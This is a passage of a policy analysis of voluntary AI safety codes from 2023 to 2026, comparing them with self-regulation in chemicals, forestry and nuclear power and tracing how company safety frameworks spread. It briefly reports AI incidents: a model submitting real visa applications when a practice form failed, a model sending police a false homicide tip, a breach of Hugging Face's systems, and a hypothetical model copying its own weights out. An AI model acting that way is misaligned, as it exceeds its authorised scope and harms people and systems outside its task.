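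A government that delegates a task can withdraw the mandate, whereas an orchestrator can only stop helping. Abbott and colleagues expect an international organisation to choose orchestration when it cannot govern directly, when suitable intermediaries exist, and when its member states disagree too much to give it stronger powers. A national government can usually legislate, but it may choose orchestration because a law could take years, the legislature is deadlocked, or officials do not know what the rule should be.

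The model fits AI poorly because the company is often both intermediary and target. When the British government asked OpenAI to write a safety framework, the framework governed OpenAI itself. An intermediary is useful because it wants the target to change and has some influence over it, but a company asked to restrain itself may not want to. Most of the AI codes fit the table's category of collaboration. Calling them orchestration overstates the government's role, unless it used the leading companies to get others to comply or brought in an outside body to check them.

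### Five codes, 2023 to early 2026

The Biden administration negotiated the White House commitments of July 2023 with their first seven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models before release, protect model weights, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated images and sound. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. Several of the promises applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. The commitments set no penalty for breaking them, and the companies intended them to last only until regulation covered the same issues.

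The G7 governments wrote the Hiroshima code of conduct, published in October 2023. It lists eleven actions for developers, from assessing risks before release to publishing reports on what a model can and cannot do. No company signed it. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich states, opened a questionnaire for developers to describe how they applied the code. Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them. The only consequence for a developer that ignores the code is an embarrassing gap in its answers. Of the seven codes, this one comes closest to true orchestration, since the G7 has no permanent staff and relies on the OECD to reach the companies.

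The British and South Korean governments obtained the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first sixteen signatories included Meta, xAI, Samsung, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and China's Zhipu, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, with thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds, but the text included no sanction for breaking that promise.

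Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, about a thousand people and organisations took part, and the final version appeared in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all three chapters, and xAI signed only the one on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. The code has no fines of its own, but the Commission can fine breaches of the Act, and a signatory that departs from the code loses a convenient way to show that it complies.

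At the New Delhi summit of February 2026, the Indian government announced a much lighter set of commitments, which foreign developers and Indian companies such as Sarvam had accepted and which carry no consequences if broken. The companies would publish aggregated, anonymous information on how people use AI, to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills, and would test their models in more languages and cultural settings.

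### The White House Accord

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the main author of the next code, according to Semafor and Politico accounts relayed in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The idea came from a conversation he had with House Speaker Mike Johnson about AI regulation concerns at a state dinner for China's president, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch of 29 September, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it. Two of Politico's five sources said that administration officials also helped to shape the text but did not say which parts, so the government's share in the drafting is unclear.

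The Accord fills one page. Each company promises what the text calls four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls on its models during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other people's systems
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing
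- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards. The government appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD came to the lunch but did not sign, and the reports don't explain why (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Microsoft signed the Paris Call of 2026 six weeks later, so it had no general objection to voluntary codes.

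The text set no penalties and, at first, no dates. After another meeting with officials, the companies promised to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and the White House said the companies wanted the independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 (iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026)). It is unclear whether officials imposed these dates or only announced them.

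### The Paris Call of 2026

French president Emmanuel Macron convened the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six signatory states (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* gives the same totals. The text published by the Dutch government lists nine states, including the United Kingdom and Japan. That figure probably includes states that took part without signing, because leaders of nine countries, including France, attended the meeting in person or by video. The US Treasury secretary also took part, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

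Unlike the Accord, the Paris Call also makes demands of governments. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) summarises the commitments. Developers are to disclose their models' known risks, build mechanisms for interrupting the models and let qualified independent experts evaluate them. Governments are to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. Developers, researchers and governments are to work together to create a common evaluation framework and put non-sensitive results in a public repository. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories present this as a continuation of the Hiroshima and Seoul texts.

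The French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power. The declaration also sets no shared limit on acceptable risk. As in Seoul, the governments left developers to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### What was new on the day

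Checking whether a code, when published, included any commitment that no signatory already met helps to show whether governments steered it or only endorsed it. A code without such a commitment may still do some good by bringing slower companies up to the level that the leading companies chose themselves.

The central promise of Seoul was to publish a framework with thresholds and to hold back any model that exceeded them. Anthropic had published such a policy in September 2023. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it promised not to release a model judged too risky until sufficient safeguards were in place. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own framework four days before the Seoul announcement. The promise therefore fails the test. But it was new for most of the other thirteen signatories, including Meta and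 Samsung, so the two governments extended a practice that three companies had begun, and they added a deadline.

By contrast, the EU code's rules on serious incidents pass the test. Under the safety chapter, a developer must send the AI Office a first report within two days if its model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten if someone has died. No signatory is known to have worked to such deadlines before. Companies already reported leaks of personal data to European authorities, but that duty would not cover, say, a model that copied its own weights out of the company's systems without authorization. Much of the credit belongs to the AI Act, which already required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, while the experts who wrote the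 code set the specific deadlines.

The table takes the commitment in each of the other codes with the best claim to be new.

| Code | Commitment | Existing practice | New? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Set up or join a forum for sharing safety information | Four signatories launched the Frontier Model Forum five days later, so they had probably planned it already | Doubtful |
| Hiroshima code, with OECD reporting from 2025 | Answer a common questionnaire on managing risks | Developers published separate reports in their own formats | Yes, from 2025 |
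| New Delhi, 2026 | Publish aggregated data on how people use AI | Anthropic and OpenAI had both done so in 2025 | No |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Put an independent board committee in charge of safety oversight | OpenAI had had one since 2024 | No |
| Paris Call of 2026 | Collect evaluation results in a public repository, in standard formats | Developers published results separately in system cards | Yes, if anyone builds it |

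The two clear passes in the table, the questionnaire and the repository, both involve coordination. No developer had created a common format before, and none could have done so alone. Filling in a form also requires little of a company. Only the EU code put a new and potentially costly duty on each company separately, and it is the only one of the seven backed by law.

The Accord's requirements also overlap with the European code, under which signatories assign oversight of serious risks to the board or a board committee and arrange internal and, where appropriate, external checks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had therefore promised much of this in Europe a year earlier. It was a bigger step for Meta, which had refused the European code and then drafted a text with a similar structure but no regulator to read the reports.

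### The shadow of hierarchy

Companies have more reason to make a demanding promise when they expect something worse if they refuse. Political scientists call the credible prospect of legislation or punishment the *shadow of hierarchy*. Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert (2008) examined voluntary environmental agreements in the European plastics and paper industries and found that the threat of EU legislation was an important reason companies made them. In 2000, for instance, PVC makers adopted targets for recycling and phasing out hazardous additives while the European Commission was considering how to regulate the material. An industry under such a threat hopes to avert the law or at least influence it, so it has a motive to promise only as much as will satisfy officials.

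Tanja Börzel and Thomas Risse (2010) point out in *Governance without a state: can it work?* that self-regulation tends to work worst where people most need a substitute for government, because a weak state cannot make a credible threat. They look for other sources of pressure, such as the law of a company's home state or the company's wish to protect its reputation. Kenya's government cannot credibly threaten OpenAI. Kenyans may benefit from a threat from the European Commission, but only if OpenAI applies the same safeguards everywhere.

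When companies signed the EU code, the Act had already passed. Its duties for general-purpose models were about to apply, and the Commission's powers to enforce them would follow a year later. Meta refused to sign but was still subject to those duties. No comparable law backed the Accord. Signing it did not relieve a company of any legal obligation, and Microsoft and Amazon incurred none by staying out. Its text says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but President Trump praised "tremendous self-policing" on the day he signed it. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that he called the Accord "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility".

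The comparison fits the theory, since the code backed by the stronger threat required more. But it is only one pair of cases, and the two texts differ in other ways. The European experts had months to work and a statute to build on. Zuckerberg's draft was signed within days of the dinner conversation where it began, and a one-page text would probably have been vague even under a more threatening president.

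Companies also faced some threat of regulation from Washington. Zuckerberg's talk with Johnson suggests that he had regulation in mind, and the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the industry. But such a threat can disappear after an election. In October 2023 President Biden followed the voluntary commitments with an order that required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

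The Justice Department's new task force on AI could make the threat stronger or weaker. Its tasks include organising criminal and civil enforcement, but also advising on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation" (National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)). It also absorbs a unit the department set up in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws. If that unit succeeds against states such as California and New York, the companies will face less pressure from the American legislatures that have been most willing to regulate them.

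### "Not optional"

The strongest American attempt to go beyond the Accord came ten days after it. On 4 October Trump had created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal AI policy. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.) That week Anthropic told the government that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website during testing, 19 of them in August and one in May. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was meant to fill in a practice copy of the form and found the real one when the copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. Another Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

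On 9 October the task force responded with a statement to every AI company, published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). It wrote that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, adding, "This notification and remediation process is not optional." The task force named no penalty and cited no statute. To support this demand, it invoked a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading laboratories, evidently the Accord, and told companies to honour their obligations. But a company drafted the Accord, and none of its four layers requires companies to notify the government of anything.

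*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the demand a rare effort by this administration to exert more power over AI developers. Officials' next steps were more tentative. In mid-October the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process, and the next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. On 17 October Clayton said that Americans wanted to know the government was "the cop on the beat", but MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) says the task force was still considering mandatory reporting. It had 120 days to send the president its recommendations. By 12 November Michael was describing progress on national standards for such reports (CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*), but the form of the duty, which had been called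 "not optional" in October, was still not settled.

### Evidence of steering

A signing ceremony is weaker evidence that governments steer a voluntary code than officials changing a draft against a company's wishes, a company accepting a duty it had opposed, or a government noticing a breach and acting on it. The EU code comes closest to providing this stronger evidence. Independent experts controlled the text, the deadlines for reporting incidents were new, and Meta found the code demanding enough that it refused to sign. But the code still lets developers define their own levels of acceptable risk.

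The Seoul commitments show a weaker kind of steering, in which governments chose a practice that some companies already followed and persuaded others to adopt it. This is arguably orchestration, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as unofficial intermediaries, though the three were also among the targets and had to change very little. Without the negotiating drafts, it is hard to tell whether the government or the companies led on the White House commitments of 2023. Governments appear to have endorsed the New Delhi commitments rather than steered them.

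The notification demand of October 2026 could become a real way for governments to steer companies, because it went beyond the Accord and applied to companies that had never signed it. Anthropic had reported its visa applications before the statement appeared, so it cannot have been responding to the demand. A better test will come when a company reports late, as several did over the summer. Some incidents became known weeks or months after they happened, and a few only because independent researchers found them.

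Officials will also need people who can tell when a report is late or incomplete. The government's testing centre, renamed from CAISI to CAISSI to include "Super Intelligence", receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give more money to the centre, which examines its models and those of other companies.

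## Whether voluntary regimes change what companies do

A code matters only if companies act differently after they sign it. AI codes are recent and there is little data on their effects, but researchers have studied the same question for about thirty years in chemicals, forestry, nuclear power and corporate responsibility in general. Their main difficulty is that companies choose whether to join.

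### Selection and effect

Suppose four of the ten companies in an industry sign a safety code. The invented figures below show the average number of accidents per company.

| | Year before the code | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies that signed | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Six that did not | 8 | 7 | −1 |

Suppose companies that sign a voluntary code go from four accidents in the first year to three in the second, while the others go from eight to seven. The code has no effect here, because the safer companies signed it and accidents fell by one in both groups. Someone could still wrongly credit the code by comparing the groups only in the second year, when signatories have four fewer accidents, or by tracking only the signatories, whose accidents fall by a quarter. If the signatories had gone down to two accidents, the code could be credited with preventing one of the two they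 avoided.

Difference-in-differences compares the change among companies that signed a code with the change among those that did not. It assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the code. That assumption is wrong if, for example, companies tend to sign just after hiring a safety chief who would have cut accidents anyway. Selection can also make an effective code look useless, if companies with bad records join to deflect criticism.

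### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, and favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people see as unsafe or untrustworthy. Every member had to adopt more than a hundred management practices but set its own targets, so a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less paper in its offices. AI developers similarly set their own thresholds.

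King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested the programme on 3,606 American chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They took the releases of listed toxic chemicals that plants must report to the government, weighted 246 of these chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant's total with the total expected for its size and industry. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and in some models they improved more slowly. The difference in those models was no longer statistically significant after accounting for lasting differences between firms, so the data show no sign of a benefit but do not establish harm. In later plant-level estimates for 1988 to 2001, plants whose owners took part raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants.

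Over the ten years that King and Lenox studied, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a report on Responsible Care's members alone would have made the programme look very successful. The pace of reductions picked up after 1990, but among companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to companies that had not joined, which would be a real effect but not the one its founders advertised.

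The association relied on members to assess themselves and, when King and Lenox wrote, had never expelled one for neglecting the codes. A board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of punishment, because it limits how far competitors may punish one another. Some AI developers now want relief from antitrust law.

The programme later became stricter. Since 2005, the American Chemistry Council, as the association is now called, has required members to certify their management systems and undergo an outside audit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna 2019) used this change to estimate the effect of certification, with data on 821 plants. According to a review by Berliner and Prakash, a 2013 draft of the paper found that participants began to pollute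 less than non-participants once outside audits were in place. The estimates may have changed before publication, so this is only modest support for audits.

### The Global Compact and ISO 14001

Members of the UN Global Compact, a programme that began in 2000, promise to respect ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. A chief executive signs a letter, and the company then files a yearly report that the UN does not verify. For most of the 2000s, a company could file nothing for four years before losing its membership. The Compact's founders chose this design because they expected companies to learn good practice from one another and feared that strict requirements would keep out those with the most to learn.

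Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, followed 2,950 American companies from 2000 to 2010. They used analysts' ratings that count a company's "strengths", such as a written human-rights policy or a recycling programme, separately from its "concerns", such as hazardous waste or labour abuses by suppliers. Companies that joined the UN Global Compact gained both strengths and concerns relative to non-members, by about 1.5 and 0.7 standard deviations respectively in the main comparison. Berliner and Prakash conclude that members took the cheap steps and skipped the expensive ones.

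Berliner and Prakash tested whether their result reflected the kind of companies that join rather than the effect of joining. The result held when they compared each member with five non-members of similar size and profit, and when they predicted membership from how many other firms in the same industry had joined. But only 42 of the 2,950 companies were members, all of them large, listed and American. Joining may also attract critics, who then find more to complain about. They looked for this extra scrutiny and found it for strengths but not for concerns, which makes this explanation less likely.

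ISO 14001 had a better result. The International Organization for Standardization published this environmental management standard in 1996. A plant must review its practices, draw up a plan and make named people responsible for it. To keep its certificate, it must pass an audit every year. Setting this up costs between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per plant. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American plants, 151 of them certified, and measured the share of time each spent violating air-pollution law in 2000 and 2001. They estimate that certification cut this share by about 7 percentage points, or roughly 25 days a year.

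The raw gap was much smaller, with certified plants in breach 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%. The estimate is larger because plants with middling records were the most likely to seek certification, so on Potoski and Prakash's model they would have done worse than average without it. This is the reverse of the invented example above, so most of the reported benefit comes from the statistical correction. The correction assumes that a plant's emissions affect its legal compliance only by changing how likely it is to join. The result holds without that assumption, but it then depends on an assumption about the shape of a statistical distribution.

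Better compliance with the law also does not necessarily mean less pollution. The other research on ISO 14001 that Berliner and Prakash review has mixed results. One study found lower emissions, another found little evidence of a reduction, and a third found that British plants did not comply with regulations any better. Potoski and Prakash attribute the success in their data to the outside audits, as plant managers and regulators had in interviews, but they did not test this directly.

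### Forests and reactors

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) certifies timber from well-managed forests, using independent inspectors who can suspend a certificate. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) compared certified and uncertified forests in Mexico before and after certification and could find no effect on deforestation. Zwerts and colleagues (2024) set up camera traps at 474 places in 14 logging concessions, seven of them certified, in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. The cameras recorded more mammals in the certified concessions, especially large and endangered species such as forest elephants and gorillas.

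These findings are compatible. Certified loggers in Central Africa have to control hunting, often by closing old logging roads, and an inspector can see whether a road is closed. Deforestation in Mexico has many causes that a forest's managers do not control. But the African study has no measurements from before certification, so the concessions that applied may already have been better run.

The best-known success is in nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO worked because another accident anywhere could have closed every reactor in the country, so each utility had a stake in the worst-run plant. INPO compared the plants' performance in front of the assembled chief executives, which embarrassed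 those whose plants did worst.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet." King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO had few companies to watch, and because the government regulated electricity markets, a careful utility did not lose customers to a careless one.

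Rees's evidence is a detailed history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American nuclear operator belonged to INPO, so Rees could not compare members with non-members, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules in the same years. Safety clearly improved, but how much of the improvement came from INPO is a matter of judgement.

### What the successes had in common

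Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied the regulator's role more systematically, using American plants subject to the Clean Air Act that had promised to police themselves. Plants were more likely to keep the promise when inspectors watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because they only wanted to make the threat go away. Plants with poor records seldom followed through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can supplement ordinary enforcement but not replace it.

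This complicates the idea of the shadow of hierarchy. A threat of legislation may get a company to sign commitments, but steady inspection does more to make it keep them. With AI, the Trump administration has tended instead to make sudden demands while leaving its testing centre short of money.

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later listed his own set of features that effective programmes share, including pressure from campaigners or a possible regulator, impartial evaluation (often by third parties), and a forum for revising the rules. The table compares frontier AI in early December 2026 with the conditions that recur in these studies.

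| Condition | Earlier regimes | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Present in ISO 14001, forest certification and, from 2005, Responsible Care | Partly. Signatories of the White House Accord promised to hire auditors, but each picks its own |
| Power to expel | On paper in Responsible Care, which did not use it; FSC inspectors can suspend a certificate | No company is known to have lost its place in a code |
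| Shared reputation | Very strong in nuclear power, strong in chemicals | Partly. An accident at one developer brings scrutiny of all, but customers can tell them apart |
| A regulator behind the scheme | Present in nuclear power | In the EU since August 2026; weak in the United States |
| Public data on results | Reported emissions in chemicals | Hardly any. Developers choose most of what they publish |
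| Limited competition | Present in nuclear power | No |

Not every successful regime met every condition. ISO 14001 had no evident way to punish a member that neglected the standard, apart from the annual audit, so expulsion may matter less than regular inspection. AI developers fit the condition on competition least well. Like the nuclear utilities, they are few and depend on one another's safety records, but unlike the utilities, they compete for customers.

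The available data limit what anyone can know about whether voluntary regimes work. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care was not working because Congress had required plants to report their emissions, whether or not they belonged to the program. AI has no similar reporting requirement, although the incident reports that Europe now requires could be a start.

### Scoring the AI commitments

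The most careful study so far is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It breaks the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and answers them from the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 signatories. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

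The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with the US institute.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The published average is 17% in one place and 22.9% in another because the detailed scores give Palantir full marks, while the text lists it among the companies that scored zero. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies had published nothing that satisfied the scorers.

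Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason to keep secret how they protect their model weights. High scores can also mislead. The average for marking AI-generated images and sound was 92%, largely because companies that made no such products passed automatically. Every company got a point for joining a safety forum because all of them belonged to the same government consortium. Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it a point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

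The scores are also weak evidence of whether signing changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. The short delay is unlikely to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises already fitted the first group's business better, which would be selection, as in the invented example. Their study has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed.

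The Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades developers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+, the highest overall grade among the eight companies, and no company got above a D for its plans to keep control of much more capable systems. The panel considers a wider range of conduct than Wang and colleagues did and can judge quality, but its grades depend on what its members think a responsible company should do, so a company could keep all its promises and still get a D. Both assessments put the same three developers at the top, but this is only partly independent confirmation because both rely heavily on what companies publish about themselves.

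### Frameworks on time, reports late

The Seoul commitments allow a better test, because they set a deadline and only three signatories already had safety frameworks. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, the evaluator METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Several of these frameworks had appeared in the last days before the Paris summit. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed, had published none. The timing and the contrast suggest that signing affected at least what companies published. But eight of the twenty signatories missed the deadline, and no government penalised them.

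One of the twelve frameworks, released by xAI in February 2025, was only a draft and applied to future models. The company said it would finish a revised version within three months. In May, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that xAI had missed this deadline. xAI released the final version in August.

Reports on particular models have also come late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing it as experimental, and published a short safety document about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, which the company denied. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its model card only in August.

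In each case the company could argue that the promise did not apply, because the codes do not define "release" or "frontier" precisely enough. Wang and colleagues recommend that codes use precise wording and that, six months after signing, each company publish a report on what it has done. The European code's fixed deadlines for incident reports leave less room for such arguments.

These lapses are small compared with a dangerous release, and publication delays are the easiest kind for outsiders to notice. If the Global Compact is a guide, companies will keep promises that only require them to produce a document and neglect those that require them to give up a product. The evidence on AI fits that pattern so far, but it is a weak test because it consists mostly of documents.

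### A rule or an accident

Pausing training costs a company more than issuing a report. If a written rule required OpenAI's two-week pause after the Hugging Face breach, the pause would be the best evidence yet that a voluntary policy can make a developer act against its commercial interest.

OpenAI did have a rule that might have applied. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework required the company to halt development of a model that reached the Critical level, as GPT-6 Astra later did, until it had specified adequate safeguards. A pause under that rule should begin when tests show that a model has reached that level and end when the safeguards are ready. OpenAI's pause began after a breach of another company's systems. The rule and the breach overlap as explanations, since the breach was itself evidence of what the models could do, but without it OpenAI would probably have kept training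 for longer.

Anthropic had already dropped its main written promise to pause, so that promise cannot explain any later halt in its training. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September looks more like the result of a standing policy, because internal tests prompted it and no outsider is known to have been harmed. However, OpenAI had improved its tests for models that exceed their authority only after the Hugging Face incident.

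Chemical companies and nuclear operators also acted after disasters, but only the nuclear operators are widely thought to have kept it up. Inspectors kept returning to each nuclear plant long after news coverage of Three Mile Island had ended. No outside body had the power to decide whether OpenAI's pause was long enough.

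## How company safety frameworks spread and entered law

METR had promoted the idea of safety frameworks, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September 2023. OpenAI's written rule on halting development is part of such a framework. By January 2026, California law required every large frontier developer to publish one and comply with it.

### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on if-then commitments. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for instance, then the company had to put stricter safeguards in place before releasing it. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level. Anthropic (2026) recalls that it defined the second and third levels in detail but left later ones largely blank, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. It activated the third level in May 2025, with filters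 that block dangerous content about chemical and biological weapons.

In August 2024, the only other detailed policies were still OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared all three that month. The latest edition, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), was published in December 2025 and covers twelve companies. The table lists these companies alongside the Seoul signatories that had not published a framework for severe risks, according to METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

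| Home country | Published a framework | Signed at Seoul or later, but published none |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (based in London), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Magic | Inflection, IBM |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung (it published one only for AI that runs on devices) |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
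| France | | Mistral |
| China | | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |

Nine companies published their first safety framework in the ten months after the Seoul summit, and no others did in the next nine months, when no deadline was pending.

Chinese organisations have written comparable texts, but in a different form. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed the AI Industry Alliance's commitments of December 2024, promising to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and be more open about their systems. The commitments do not require capability thresholds. The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025 does propose thresholds, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risk. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published the framework, which binds no company.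 When the laboratory tested a range of Chinese and foreign models against it, none crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation.

### How a policy spreads

Political scientists call it *diffusion* when one actor's policy choice depends on the earlier choices of others. In *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (2006), a study of how free markets and democracy spread between countries, Beth Simmons, Frank Dobbin and Geoffrey Garrett distinguished four mechanisms: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. Two companies may adopt similar policies at about the same time because they reacted separately to the same event. Similarity and timing therefore do not prove diffusion, but each mechanism should leave its own kind of evidence.

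Under coercion, a stronger party rewards adoption or penalizes refusal, so adoptions should cluster around its deadlines. They did before the Paris summit, although the worst penalty the governments threatened was embarrassment. Official pressure had begun earlier, when the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit of November 2023 and recommended "responsible capability scaling", a term close to Anthropic's. OpenAI's first framework appeared about six weeks after the Bletchley summit, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still cites the British guidance.

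Competition may have helped spread the frameworks, if companies adopted them because a rival's framework was winning over customers, recruits or officials. Anthropic hoped for this effect and called it a "race to the top". The order of adoption is consistent with it, since two of Anthropic's closest rivals were the next to adopt frameworks. However, no company is known to have lost a contract for lack of a framework. There is clearer evidence of competition in the clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a rival's are weaker.

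A company learns when others' experience changes its view of what works. In footnotes to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Anthropic also learned from its own lapses. It admits in its version log (2026) that it finished one round of tests three days late. It then lengthened the testing interval from three months to six so that its teams would not rush. These lessons concern how to write and run a framework. Nobody had evidence that another company's framework had prevented harm, so learning is unlikely to explain why companies adopted one in the first place.

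Emulation means copying respected peers because adopting a safety framework has become the mark of a responsible developer, whether or not the policy suits the company. The evidence for it is a framework whose contents fit the familiar format badly. Cohere's framework, for example, covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and METR finds no capability thresholds in it. Cohere sells mostly to businesses and may have judged catastrophic risks irrelevant to its models, but then it had little need for this kind of document.

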